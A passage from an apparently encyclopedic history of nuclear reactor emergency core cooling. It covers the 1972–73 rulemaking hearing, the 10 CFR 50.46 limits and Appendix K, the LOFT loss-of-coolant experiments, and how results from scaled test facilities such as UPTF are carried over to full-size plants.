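Researchers at Oak Ridge privately had similar doubts. Their tests showed that cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F, so a temperature limit alone could not guarantee that it would survive. In December the board considering a licence for Indian Point II, near New York City, announced that it did not have enough information to grant one.

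### The hearing of 1972 and 1973

By then the Commission had agreed to hold a public hearing on the criteria, and the hearing began in January 1972. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, for which the UCS provided the technical case. The proceedings took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages, according to *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, a history of the controversy.

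The manufacturers had held for years that their designs had ample safety margins and that the Commission spent too much on accidents that would never happen. The standard accident began with a main pipe breaking completely and instantly. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry committee on safety research, said in 1968 that nobody could simulate this "because things don't break that way". The manufacturers also maintained that cladding would survive up to 2,700°F. Leeper (1973), in *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems*, defended the existing systems more carefully, arguing that no single rig had to imitate a whole reactor because computer models checked against many different experiments could provide the necessary assurance.

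That argument depends on how well the models had done in the checks, which experts disagreed about. The Commission released internal memoranda and called witnesses from Oak Ridge and from Aerojet Nuclear, the company then running the Idaho tests. Some of these witnesses disagreed with the regulatory staff on technical points. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) acknowledges that two staff members had also largely opposed the staff's original position. The ACRS told the hearing that some parts of the analysis were not yet proven to be on the safe side, but that the reactors could operate without undue risk if the criteria were used appropriately.

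The hearing covered only whether the cooling system would control the accident if a large pipe broke. This kept the subject manageable but excluded the manufacturers' strongest point, that such breaks were extremely improbable.

Meanwhile, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked the Commission to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power. The Commission refused, and found that none of the experts the petitioners cited supported a shutdown. Robinson (1975), in *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth, Petitioners, v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, upheld the refusal, accepting that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety and that most of the witnesses thought the interim criteria gave it. The judge left the agency to decide who was right about the steam and the water.

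### The limits adopted in 1973

In December 1973 the Commission announced the final rule, which became section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.46). It sets limits on what a plant's owner may calculate for the worst loss-of-coolant accident:

- The peak cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C).
- Oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of the thickness of the cladding at any point.
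- The hydrogen produced may not exceed 1 percent of what would result if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.

The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as decay heat requires.

The oxidation limit was new, and it answered the problem that Oak Ridge had found. The amount of metal consumed, w, grows with time t and absolute temperature T roughly as

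w² = A t e^(−Q/RT)

where A and Q are measured constants and R is the gas constant. With the constants that the rule prescribes, two minutes at 2,500°F and 35 minutes at 1,950°F consume amounts of metal within about 20 percent of each other. The depth of oxidation is thus a better guide to brittleness than either time or temperature alone. The same equation shows what the Commission gained by lowering the temperature limit by 100°F. At 2,300°F the cladding reaches a given depth of oxidation in little more than half the time it takes at 2,200°F. The rule needs both limits because hotter metal also dissolves more oxygen, which can make it brittle before the oxide layer is very thick.

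### Appendix K

The limits mean little without rules for the calculation, since a program with optimistic assumptions could show almost any plant staying below 2,200°F. Appendix K of the regulations therefore requires pessimistic assumptions. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Subject | What the calculation must assume |
|---|---|
| Reactor power | 102 percent of the licensed level when the pipe breaks |
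| Decay heat | 20 percent more than the 1971 industry standard |
| Emergency water | All water injected during the bypass period is lost |
| Cooling as the vessel empties | Once steam has blanketed a spot on a rod, efficient boiling does not return there |
| Oxidation | The steam never runs short |
| Slow reflooding | Below one inch a second, steam alone cools the rods |
| Equipment | The most damaging single failure in the emergency system also occurs |

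The calculation has to assume that all the emergency water injected in that period is lost, so it doesn't depend on how the Semiscale result is interpreted. If the rig represented a real reactor well, nearly all of that water would go out through the break; if it didn't, much of the water would reach the core. A plant that stays within the limits after losing all of it is safe on this point in either case. For faster reflooding, the calculation may use the FLECHT results, but at the slow rates where the evidence was weakest, it has to ignore any cooling by droplets.

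The rule also requires owners to calculate how the cladding swells and bursts. No simple pessimistic assumption would be adequate, because swelling and bursting change how easily heat leaves the fuel pellets, let steam inside the tube, and narrow the channel for water.

### Pessimism in place of evidence

Regulators need to know only that the temperature stays below the limit, so an upper bound is enough. If engineers choose a value on the harmful side for every uncertain quantity, the calculated temperature should be higher than the real one. They therefore did not have to predict the accident accurately, which they could not do in 1973. Tests at LOFT later let them measure how pessimistic Appendix K was, and in 1988 regulators began to accept realistic calculations with stated uncertainties as an alternative.

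However, the bound holds only if the program includes every process that matters and the analysts know which direction is harmful. Adding extra decay heat to the calculation does not allow for a process that nobody has thought of. Such a process caused the SPERT explosion, and the calculations also omitted the loss of emergency water until late 1970. Even the assumption about lost water depends on a calculation, because the program has to determine when the bypass period ends. Hanson and colleagues found that hot walls in Semiscale could keep holding water back long after the vessel had emptied. They attributed much of this to the rig's small size, but if it happened in a power reactor, a program that ended the bypass period too early would count water that had not reached the core.

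Finlayson (1975), in *Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness for light water nuclear power reactors*, used testimony from the hearing to examine the question independently at the California Institute of Technology. The ACRS had named fifteen quantities whose treatment had not been proved to be on the safe side, including the heat stored in the fuel, the flow through broken pipes and the brittleness of the cladding. Finlayson reviewed nearly all of them and considered the speed at which water refills the core especially important. The study recommended setting a minimum for that speed, or for the cooling it provides, and running more large-scale tests. A minimum reflooding rate would have given designers a target for the equipment itself, but showing that a plant could meet it would still have required a calculation, which is why the larger tests mattered.

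### The criteria since 1973

The dispute helped to end the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation. The 1973 limits remained in force for decades afterward, though the NRC relaxed some of the assumptions behind them. For example, GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2000) describes an amendment that allowed owners to assume a smaller margin above licensed power.

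The most serious later challenge to the limits came from tests at Argonne in the 2000s. Cladding slowly corrodes and absorbs hydrogen during years of service in hot water, and the tests showed that this hydrogen can make it brittle well before oxidation reaches 17 percent. The 17 percent limit was based on experiments with fresh metal, and the pessimistic assumptions of Appendix K did not make up for the difference. In 2014 the NRC proposed lowering the permitted oxidation as hydrogen content rises. Its staff sent the commissioners a final version in 2016, but the 1973 limits were still in force in 2025.

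Others wanted to replace the temperature and oxidation limits altogether. A petition to the NRC proposed instead capping the share of fuel rods that may burst, at 1 percent for small breaks and 10 percent for large ones. This would limit the release of radioactive material from the fuel more directly, but owners would have to predict reliably whether individual rods would burst. The agency rejected the petition in July 2025, as PRIA's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025) reports.

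In July 2026, the NRC proposed a much broader revision, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would let owners propose their own acceptance criteria, based on risk or performance, in place of prescriptive ones. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism" (*A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, Nuclear News, 2026). Public comments were due by 31 August. The proposal also adds requirements for a problem that the 1973 limits do not address. Fuel pellets that have spent a long time in a reactor can crumble when they overheat, and the fragments can escape through a burst tube into the cooling water.

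## The LOFT loss-of-coolant experiments

When the Atomic Energy Commission adopted its cooling limits in 1973, the reactor meant to test them was still unfinished. The Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, was a small pressurised water reactor in Idaho with real nuclear fuel, and its operators could open a break in the cooling circuit within milliseconds. Phillips Petroleum started the project in 1963, but the first test with a hot nuclear core did not take place until December 1978. That month, Time reported that critics were still complaining that no core cooling system had ever had a real test.

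### From a planned meltdown to a cooling test

According to Idaho National Laboratory, the original plan was to fill a 50-megawatt reactor and its containment building with instruments, run the reactor, and then withhold the coolant to see what happened. In the final test, engineers would break an 18-inch pipe, delay the control rods and let the core destroy itself.

Construction of LOFT began in October 1964, but the design was soon out of date. Commercial plants were changing from stainless steel cladding to zirconium alloy, so in 1965 Phillips changed LOFT's fuel to match and had to redo the safety studies. Doubts about containment buildings then made emergency cooling more important. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) dates the change of mission to May 1967. LOFT's new purpose was to check the computer programs that predicted loss-of-coolant accidents,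 measure the safety margins of emergency cooling, and look for unexpected events or thresholds.

Settling the new objectives and design took two more years. Milton Shaw, the Commission's head of reactor development, had come from the navy's nuclear programme and imposed strict quality standards on the project. Shaw blamed Phillips for the delays. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, the Idaho scientists blamed Shaw and saw no reason to build a short-term experiment to standards meant to protect a submarine's crew.

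### A small reactor with one broken loop

LOFT's core had 1,300 fuel rods, each 1.68 metres long, while each reactor at the Zion power station in Illinois had 39,372 rods, each 3.68 metres long. Apart from their length, LOFT's rods closely resembled commercial ones, and in the second nuclear test the hottest of them produced as much heat per metre as the hottest at Zion.

One working loop, with a steam generator and two pumps, represented three of the four loops in a large plant. The fourth was a dummy loop that ended in two quick-opening valves. These valves could reproduce a complete break in a main inlet pipe in about 20 milliseconds, with water pouring from both ends into a large tank. Before each nuclear test, the operators ran the reactor long enough to build up about 90 percent of the decay heat that continuous running would produce, whereas the SPERT cores had almost no decay heat.

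### Cold tests before hot ones

The engineers approached the full accident in steps. They first checked that the valves worked and that the tank could withstand the rush of water and steam. Next they emptied the whole circuit from working temperature and pressure, with a dummy in place of the core. In these tests they started with a half-size break, moved to a full-size one without emergency water, and then added the water. This let them see where the water went without putting any fuel at risk.

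For the next test, L1-5, the LOFT team installed the nuclear fuel but kept all the control rods in to prevent a chain reaction. This let them find out whether the sudden loss of pressure would damage the core before they had to shut down a running reactor under the same forces. The test also gave the operators practice.

They used nuclear heat only after that. They skipped a planned low-power test, L2-1, because the cold tests and experiments on single rods in another reactor had already provided most of the information it could add. L2-2 began at 24.9 megawatts, about half of full power, and the fuel cladding peaked at only 516°C. Five months later, L2-3 began at 36.7 megawatts, which put the fuel in conditions typical of a commercial plant.

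### Early rewetting in L2-2 and L2-3

On 9 December 1978 the valves opened for L2-2, and for about five seconds the cladding heated up much as predicted. Then it began to cool throughout the core. Eight seconds after the break, the cladding was back at the boiling point of the water, although no emergency water entered the circuit until 12 seconds. The same thing happened in L2-3, where the cladding peaked at 641°C after five seconds. Leach and Linebarger (1979), in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, traced the cooling to the balance of two flows:

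flow up through the core ≈ flow in from the working loop − flow out through the broken inlet pipe

At first the break discharged more water than the working loop supplied, so the flow through the core reversed and steam soon covered the hottest rods. The escaping water was still below its boiling point, so a large mass of it could pass through the break each second. After three or four seconds, hotter water from the core reached the break and flashed to steam as it left. A mixture of steam and water takes up more room than the same mass of water, so less mass escaped each second. Meanwhile, the pumps kept pushing cooler water into the vessel at nearly the original rate.

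By five seconds after the break, about 60 kilograms more water was entering each second than leaving. The surplus flowed down the outside of the core and rose through it at about one metre a second, wetting the rods from the bottom up. After only a few seconds of this, the fuel dried out and heated up again, to a lower peak than before, until the emergency water flooded the core about a minute after the break.

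Tests in electrically heated rigs such as Semiscale had not shown this. Their heaters were solid, so water had to remove much of the heat stored inside a rod before its surface could cool. In a nuclear rod, the oxide pellets conduct heat poorly and a narrow gap separates them from the cladding, a thin metal tube. Water can therefore cool the cladding quickly while the pellets are still hot. Modro and colleagues cite calculations showing that a nuclear rod can cool four to five times as fast as a Semiscale heater.

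### How far the predictions missed

The program used to predict L2-2 had overestimated the flow through the break by as much as 120 kilograms a second, so the calculated flow through the core stagnated while the real flow was rising. After analysts cut the calculated break flow by about 15 percent and changed the steam content at which the program switched from one flow formula to another, the program reproduced the early rewetting.

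They used the adjusted program to predict L2-3, which differed from the previous test mainly in power. The calculated flows matched the measurements very well, but the program again failed to predict the rewetting. This time the error was in the formulas for heat transfer from hot cladding to water, so fitting the program to one test had not made it reliable for the next.

Reeder (1979), in *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3*, compares six calculations with the measured peak of 641°C.

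| Calculation | Error in peak cladding temperature |
|---|---|
| TRAC-P1A with a revised rewetting formula | About 5°C too low |
| TRAC-P1A | About 50°C too high |
| Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer | About 95°C too high |
| RELAP4/MOD6 | About 100°C too high |
| RETRAN | About 120°C too high |
| WREM | About 575°C too high |

The first five were meant to be realistic. WREM followed the pessimistic rules used for licensing, and its result works out at about 1,215°C, slightly above the legal limit of 1,204°C. On this evidence the licensing method was very pessimistic. But some of the error came from a process that the programs failed to reproduce, and the error was on the safe side only because that process happened to cool the fuel. The SPERT predictions had also missed a process, a different one that destroyed the core.

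### L2-5 and the later large breaks

The early rewetting depended on the pumps, which might lose power in a real accident, though heavy flywheels would normally keep them turning for a while. For L2-5, on 16 June 1982, the operators switched the pumps off within a second of the break and left the flywheels disconnected. Adams (1982) calls this sequence highly improbable in *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-5*. The team chose it to test whether the licensing assumptions would still be pessimistic without the helpful surge of water.

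The surge did not come, and although some water fell back into the upper half of the core after 12 seconds, the hottest part stayed dry. Bayless and Divine (1982), in *Experiment Data Report for LOFT Large Break Loss-of-Coolant Experiment L2-5*, report that the temperature peaked 28 seconds after the break at 1,078 kelvins (805°C), with an uncertainty of 13 degrees. Emergency water began to flow at 17 seconds and had cooled the whole core by 65 seconds. Chemical analysis of the water showed that no rod had burst.

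The predicted peak temperature for L2-5 was within about 5 degrees of the measured one, but this was probably partly luck, since the prediction put the peak at 7 seconds instead of 28 and left out the cooling from above.

Ten countries funded further tests from 1983 to 1985, and in the last one researchers deliberately melted fuel. An earlier test in this series, LP-LB-1, combined higher power and an early pump stop with much less emergency water than American rules assumed. It produced the highest cladding temperature of the four tests below.

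| Test | Starting power | Pumps | Peak cladding temperature | Fuel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2 | 24.9 MW | Kept running | 516°C (789 K) | Used again in L2-3 |
| L2-3 | 36.7 MW | Kept running | 641°C (914 K) | No sign of damage |
| L2-5 | 36.0 MW | Stopped within a second | 805°C (1,078 K) | No rods burst; slight deformation possible |
| LP-LB-1 | 49.3 MW | Stopped within a second | 988°C (1,261 K) | No rods burst; deformation possible |

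In these large-break tests, Modro and colleagues found that only a small part of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core, whereas the first Semiscale rig had lost about 90 percent of its emergency water that way. Hot vessel walls delayed the water by two seconds at most.

In December 1984 the team planned to hold back the emergency water so that some fuel rods would burst and the team could measure the radioactive material they released. But nitrogen left in a pipe pushed about 200 kilograms of water into the top of the vessel too early, and this alone cooled most of the core. The team had to wait nearly six minutes for the fuel to get hot enough, after which eight rods burst.

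### Small breaks after Three Mile Island

Until March 1979, regulators and researchers had concentrated on large breaks. Then a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and water escaped slowly for hours. The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank partly filled with steam that keeps the circuit under pressure. The operators saw a high water level in this tank, took it to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and cut back the emergency cooling water.

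LOFT's managers quickly added a test, L3-0, and ran it on 31 May 1979. They opened the relief valve on LOFT's pressuriser with no nuclear heat in the core. They left the data unprocessed for three weeks so that analysts could finish their predictions without seeing the results.

The water level in the pressuriser fell at first. After 48 seconds, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and 25 seconds later the gauge showed the pressuriser as full. The reading stayed at full for more than 20 minutes, while steam collected in the pipe leading out of the reactor. The gauge also read too high because it did not correct for temperature. A high level in the pressuriser therefore did not prove that the reactor was full.

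None of the programs predicted the pressure accurately once both water and steam were passing through the valve. Nobody knew how the valve behaved in those conditions. Two of the programs also failed to predict that the pressuriser would fill. Leach and Linebarger concluded that prediction was less advanced for small breaks than for large ones.

Engineers had run four more small-break tests by September 1980, all from nearly full power. They particularly wanted to know whether operators should stop the main pumps. Running pumps help to cool the core but can also drive more water out of the break. *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L3-5/L3-5A* (Adams, 1980) describes a test that imitated the break of a four-inch pipe with the pumps stopped at once. Engineers planned a companion test with the pumps left running.

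With the pumps off, hot water rose from the core and cooler water returned from the steam generator, so the water kept circulating without power. After 25 minutes only 61 percent of the original water was left, but by then the emergency pumps were replacing water as fast as it escaped, and the core stayed covered. The operators later closed the break and used the steam generator to cool the reactor, finishing more than three hours after the start. The predictions had the main events in the right order, but not always at the right time. For example, the pressuriser emptied after 22 seconds instead of the predicted 63.

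Right after L2-5, the operators tried to keep the water level just above the core, guided by thermometers higher in the vessel. The fuel was overheating before 200 seconds, but the thermometers did not show it until about 370 seconds. Power station operators who relied on such readings could have uncovered the core without knowing it.

### Did the thermometers cool the fuel?

The engineers had welded 186 thermocouples (electrical thermometers) to the outside of 76 fuel rods. Each one added a little surface area to its rod, like a cooling fin. Critics suspected that the early rewetting had cooled only the thermocouples and the metal next to them.

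An early experiment seemed to support the idea that thermocouples welded to the surface of the fuel rods had caused the rewetting. A solid electric heater with thermocouples on its surface cooled in about half the time that a bare one took. But solid heaters were poor imitations of nuclear fuel, and when researchers repeated the test using a heater with pellets and a gap, the thermocouples made almost no difference to how fast it cooled. Real fuel rods in another Idaho reactor, the Power Burst Facility, also rewetted with or without surface thermocouples. In a later LOFT test, thermometers in the middle of the fuel recorded the same sudden cooling in rods that had nothing welded to their surface, which showed that the rewetting was real.

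The peak temperatures are less certain. In the Power Burst Facility, rods with surface thermocouples peaked 101 to 115 degrees lower than rods without them, because the thermocouples delayed steam from covering the rod and also acted as cooling fins. Modro and colleagues had no agreed correction for LOFT. If its readings were too low by the same amount, most of the error in the realistic predictions for L2-3 would disappear. The licensing-type calculation would still be more than 450 degrees too high, and even the LP-LB-1 peak would stay about 100 degrees below the limit.

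### How much LOFT says about a large plant

LOFT showed that emergency cooling could work in a real nuclear core, even with some of the equipment assumed to have failed. The tests covered accidents that the team had chosen and used new or lightly used fuel, not fuel that had spent years in a power station. Commercial rods contain pressurised gas, which can make hot cladding swell, whereas the rods in test L2-5 were unpressurised. A 1983 test partly addressed this difference by using pressurised rods in the central bundle, and none burst.

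The core was also less than half the normal length, and water takes longer to rise through a taller one. The FLECHT tests had used full-length rods, but heated them electrically. The small number of rods matters too, because cooling was uneven even in LOFT. Water falling from above reached some outer bundles and missed others. In *Thermal Hydraulics of LOFT Large Break Experiments and its Simulations with DRUFAN-02*, Wahba and Pointner attribute most of the errors in their simulated cladding temperatures to such differences across the core, and a wider core could have more of them.

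Leach and Linebarger argued that LOFT was a good model of a large plant. They calculated the same accidents for Zion and got flows and temperatures very similar to those measured at LOFT, including the early rewetting. They concluded that the licensing rules were more pessimistic than anyone had thought. But they made the Zion calculation with a program they had adjusted to fit LOFT test L2-2, so it was not independent evidence about a large reactor. Early rewetting also depends on the plant's design. Modro and colleagues expected it in plants with four inlet pipes, were unsure about those with three, and thought it would probably never happen in those with two.

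## From reduced-size test facilities to full-size reactors

LOFT produced 50 megawatts of heat, while a large power reactor produces 3,000 or more. Before applying temperatures measured in LOFT to a plant sixty times as powerful, engineers have to work out which parts of an accident stay the same in a larger plant. This problem, called scaling, affects both how they design a test facility and how far they should trust its results.

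### Shrinking a reactor without changing the clock

Ideally, a small facility would go through the same pressures and temperatures as the large plant, at the same times. In any part of the circuit, the energy in each cubic metre of water and steam, e, changes at the rate

de/dt = (Q + W_in h_in − W_out h_out) / V

where Q is the heating power, V is the volume, W_in and W_out are the flows in and out in kilograms per second, and h is the energy that each kilogram carries with it. Dividing Q, V and both flows by 60 leaves the rate unchanged. A facility that uses real water at real pressure, and keeps the plant's ratio of power to volume, should therefore heat up and lose pressure on the plant's timetable. The flow through a break depends on its area and on the condition of the water behind it, so the designers divide the area of the break by 60 too.

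Designers used power-to-volume scaling for LOFT, Semiscale and most other integral test facilities, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *A state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications* (2017).

The method sets a facility's volume but not its shape. Gravity pushes water into the core with a pressure that depends on the height of the water column, so many facilities keep the plant's full height and reduce only the cross-sectional area. If the volume is reduced by a factor of 60, widths shrink by the square root of 60, or about 7.7, and a vessel 4.4 metres across becomes a pipe 57 centimetres across. LOFT was a compromise because its core was shorter than a full-size plant's.

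A smaller vessel has too much wall for the water it holds, whatever its shape. A vessel at a quarter of the length in every direction has one-sixteenth of the wall area and one sixty-fourth of the volume, so each litre of water touches four times as much wall. (LOFT's ratio of 60 corresponds to almost exactly this size.) In a full-height vessel that is 7.7 times narrower, each litre touches 7.7 times as much side wall. The hot steel boils too much water early in the test, as it did at Semiscale, and the facility loses too much heat to its surroundings later. A narrow vessel also leaves little room for the water on one side to behave differently from the water on the other.

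If the height is reduced as well but the plant's flow speeds are kept, falling water takes too long relative to pumped water. At a quarter of the length, pumped water completes the circuit in a quarter of the time it takes in the plant, but falling water still takes half the time. Gravity would have to be four times as strong for both times to shrink equally. Engineers call any mismatch of this kind a scaling distortion.

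### Deciding what to get right

Since some distortion is unavoidable, designers first decide which processes matter most. A panel of experts divides the accident into stages, lists the processes that might occur in each, and ranks them by their effect on a chosen result, such as the peak cladding temperature, and by how well they are understood. Bhowmik, Sabharwall and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling methodologies and similarity analysis for thermal hydraulics test facility development*, explain that the important but poorly understood processes determine what the experiments must measure.

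For each important process, designers then look for a dimensionless group, a ratio of two competing effects in which the units cancel. If the ratio has the same value in the model and the plant, the competition should turn out the same way. Two common examples are

Ri = gβΔT L / u²  and  Re = uL / ν

The Richardson number, Ri = gβΔTL/u², compares buoyancy with the momentum of the flow, and the Reynolds number, Re = uL/ν, compares momentum with viscosity. Here L is a length, u the speed of the water, ΔT a temperature difference, β the rate at which water expands with temperature, ν its viscosity and g the acceleration due to gravity. In a quarter-scale facility using the same water at the same temperatures, the water must move at half the speed to keep the Richardson number the same, but at four times the speed to keep the Reynolds number the same. Designers usually match the Richardson number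 and let the Reynolds number differ, because its exact value makes little difference once a flow is strongly turbulent.

A real accident involves dozens of such groups. Hierarchical two-tiered scaling, a method from around 1990, puts them in order. Working from the top down, analysts divide the plant into parts and give each process in a part the number

Π = ωτ

where ω is the fraction by which the process alone would change the energy or mass in that part each second, and τ is the time the fluid spends there. Suppose hot walls add 1 percent to the water's energy each second and the water passes through in five seconds. Then Π is 0.05, and the designers can probably neglect the walls. In a model with four times as much wall per litre, Π rises to 0.2, which may be too much to neglect. Analysts then work from the bottom up, studying the physics of the few processes that matter most.

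The designers can use this to determine how large a distortion is, but not how much distortion they can accept. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found no agreed threshold and considers the effect of distortions on predictions for a full-size plant still difficult to quantify. The ranking also changes during the accident, so a facility may accurately reproduce how the vessel empties but not how it refills.

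### One accident in five facilities

Engineers also look for distortions by running the same accident in facilities of different sizes, matching the starting conditions, the scaled break and the timing of the operators' actions. They call these counterpart tests. In one set, five facilities (LOBI, SPES, PSB, BETHSY and LSTF) simulated a small break. All five had the full height of a power plant, but their volumes ranged from 1/712 of the plant's at LOBI to 1/48 at LSTF. The accident took broadly the same course in all of them.

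That is good evidence that volume made little difference within this range. But all five facilities were tall and thin, so they shared many of the same distortions, and comparing them could not reveal an effect that appears only in a wide vessel. One such effect appeared in the part of the reactor that had caused the trouble at Semiscale.

### Falling water against rising steam

Steam rising through the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap around the core, can stop emergency water from falling through it. Whether this happens depends mainly on the steam's speed. Engineers had two ways to convert the critical speed for a small vessel to the critical speed for a large one.

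One was the Wallis formula from the Semiscale dispute. Rearranged, it gives a dimensionless group, the Wallis number:

j* = v √ρ_s / √( gD(ρ_w − ρ_s) )

Here v is the steam flow in cubic metres per second divided by the channel's area, ρ_s and ρ_w are the densities of steam and water, and D is the channel's size. If the steam stops all the water at a fixed value of j*, the critical steam velocity grows with the square root of the channel's size.

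The Kutateladze number replaces D with a length that depends on surface tension, σ:

K = v √ρ_s / [ gσ(ρ_w − ρ_s) ]^(1/4)

Glaeser and Rohatgi (2019), in *Scaling Ability of the Counter-Current Flow Limitation (CCFL) Correlations*, derive the critical steam velocity from the waves that steam raises on a film of water. Surface tension holds small waves together, but the steam tears larger ones apart and carries the droplets upwards. The length that separates small waves from large ones is only 2.4 millimetres for water and steam at four times atmospheric pressure. The walls of a narrow channel limit the waves, so the critical velocity depends on the channel's size, but in a wide channel the waves never grow large enough for the far wall to affect them, and the critical velocity is the same however big the vessel is.

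The table shows how much the two rules differ for vessels used in the American and German tests. It starts from the one-fifth-scale model and uses vessel diameter as the measure of size, because *Progress on ECC Bypass Scaling* (Rothe, Crowley and Block, 1978) reports that the gap's circumference fitted the data better than its width.

| Vessel | Outer diameter of gap | Width of gap | Critical steam velocity, Wallis | Critical steam velocity, Kutateladze |
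|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creare, 1/30 scale | 15 cm | 0.6 cm | 0.4 | 1 |
| Creare, 1/15 scale | 29 cm | 1.3 or 2.5 cm | 0.6 | 1 |
| Creare, 1/5 scale | 89 cm | 3.8 cm | 1 | 1 |
| Full-size test vessel | 487 cm | 25 cm | 2.3 | 1 |

Rothe and his co-authors worked at Creare, a New Hampshire engineering firm that tested small vessels for the NRC. By 1978 they had shown that the Wallis number fitted nearly all the data from small vessels, and that steam shut the water out completely at a value of about 0.16. But tests in pipes 15 and 25 centimetres wide suggested that the Kutateladze number applied instead at larger sizes. If so, steam would shut the water out of a full-size reactor at a Wallis number of only 0.04, or a quarter of the speed predicted from the small vessels.

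Rothe and colleagues wrote that they did not know how to extrapolate to full size and could not even put a lower limit on the critical velocity. They thought the next larger facilities, at two-fifteenths of full size, were still too small to settle the matter. They also found plausible an argument that the water in a large vessel might run down one side while the steam went up the other, but no experiment was big enough to check it. In 1981 an NRC evaluation of the small tests recommended using the Kutateladze number, the more pessimistic choice, for full-size vessels.

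### The Upper Plenum Test Facility

West Germany, Japan and the United States considered building a complete full-size test plant but rejected it as too expensive and technically impractical. Instead they divided the work in what became known as the 2D/3D Program, named after the two- and three-dimensional flows it studied. Japan built two facilities with electrically heated cores, at about one-twentieth of a plant's volume. West Germany built the Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF), which had a full-size reactor vessel and pipes but no core. Nozzles injected steam and water where the core would have been. The United States supplied instruments and a system code called TRAC to connect the results. Damerell and Simons (1993), in *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program*, put the cost at about $500 million over 15 years.

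UPTF had four inlet pipes, one of them broken. When the engineers injected cold water through the other three, the water ran down one side of the vessel. Nearly all the water from the pipe next to the broken one went straight out through the break. Water from the two pipes on the far side fell to the bottom almost undisturbed, even with 320 kilograms of steam a second rising from the core. Because the vessel was nearly five metres across, the steam could take an easier way out than through the falling water.

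In a 1990 memorandum, *Emergency Core Coolant Bypass in a PWR*, Beckjord, the NRC's head of research, compared the results with the two rules. For the conditions of UPTF's Test 6, the Kutateladze formula based on Creare's one-fifth-scale data predicted that no water would reach the bottom of the vessel. The Wallis formula predicted about a tenth of the amount that actually reached it.

Damerell and Simons nevertheless found that the Wallis number came closer to predicting the steam flow at which a given amount of water got through. A modest error in steam flow can cause a large error in the amount of water. In one of Creare's small vessels, a 30 percent error in steam flow could make the difference between 20 percent of the water getting through and all of it. But both rules assume that steam meets water all the way round the gap, which was no longer true at full size.

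Glaeser had earlier proposed a formula that takes account of where the water enters. For pipes at an angle θ from the break, in a gap of outer diameter d, it uses the length

L = (πd/2) sin²(θ/2)

and the steam flow needed to stop the water completely is proportional to L. A pipe at 135 degrees from the break can therefore withstand nearly six times as much steam as one at 45 degrees. The formula fits the UPTF data well, but Glaeser derived it from those data, so the agreement is not an independent test. Glaeser and Rohatgi conclude that nobody can extrapolate to a reactor from vessels smaller than about one-ninth of its circumference.

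Factors other than size also mattered. The larger Japanese facility, at 1/21 of a plant's volume, showed no difference between the pipes, and its vessel began to refill only when the pressure had almost stopped falling. LOFT was even smaller, but its results were closer to UPTF's.

### What the full-size vessel changed

In a UPTF test that simulated the last part of the emptying stage, water began to collect in the bottom of the vessel while the pressure was still between 8 and 11 times atmospheric. From then on, it collected at about 90 percent of the injection rate. That figure includes steam that condensed on the cold water and came down with it, which probably helps to explain why it exceeded the share injected through the two far pipes. Appendix K counts all of this water as lost. Damerell and Simons estimate that the earlier refilling would shorten the time the core spends without cooling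 by about 10 seconds and leave the cladding about 100 degrees cooler when reflooding begins.

Some conditions worsened with size. During reflooding, steam flowing towards the break picked up more water in a large vessel than in a small one. This loss of water, together with boiling on the hot walls, could lower the water level in the downcomer by up to a metre, reducing the pressure that pushes water into the core. Safety calculations had usually assumed a full downcomer. The lower level made the cladding only about 15 degrees hotter, but this still reduced the safety margin.

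UPTF also had distortions. Its walls gave off only a fifth to a third as much heat as a power reactor's, which made it easier for water to flow down, but its pumps injected only 500 kilograms of water a second through each pipe, compared with 700 to 970 in American plants, which made it harder. Beckjord judged that these differences tended to cancel out and that a computer code could correct for the rest. Applying the results to plants with pipes at other angles, or with a metal shield inside the gap, requires more care.

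### How a code carries the result to a power station

A system code divides the plant into perhaps hundreds of volumes and calculates how mass, energy and momentum move between them. The conservation laws behind these calculations hold at any size, but the code calculates how hard steam drags on water and how fast a wet surface cools from closure laws, which are formulas that researchers have fitted to experiments, often in narrow pipes with a steady flow. The code also needs a map of the conditions under which bubbles, droplets or a film form, and most of the evidence for such maps comes from small pipes too.

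UPTF tests showed both the value and the weaknesses of the TRAC code. In one run of Test 6, 47 percent of the injected water reached the bottom of the vessel. An early version of TRAC, MOD1, calculated 24 percent. A revised version, MOD2, calculated 47 percent and generally came within 20 percent of the measurements in tests of this kind. Analysts had to divide the downcomer into eight sectors instead of four before the code reproduced the one-sided flow. They ran both versions after the test, so the exact match is weaker evidence of MOD2's accuracy than a correct prediction would have been. MOD1's error had a limited effect on the calculated peak cladding temperature, raising it by no more than 19 degrees.

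Analysts can check the step from a test facility to a plant by giving their plant model the starting conditions of a small test, with the flows and powers scaled up, and seeing whether the same events follow. They can also model three systems: the plant, a perfectly scaled copy of it, and the facility as built. Differences between the copy and the facility show the effect of practical compromises, such as heat losses and slow valves. These checks reveal errors in the models and distortions in the facility, but a closure law that is wrong at full size will also be wrong in the plant model.

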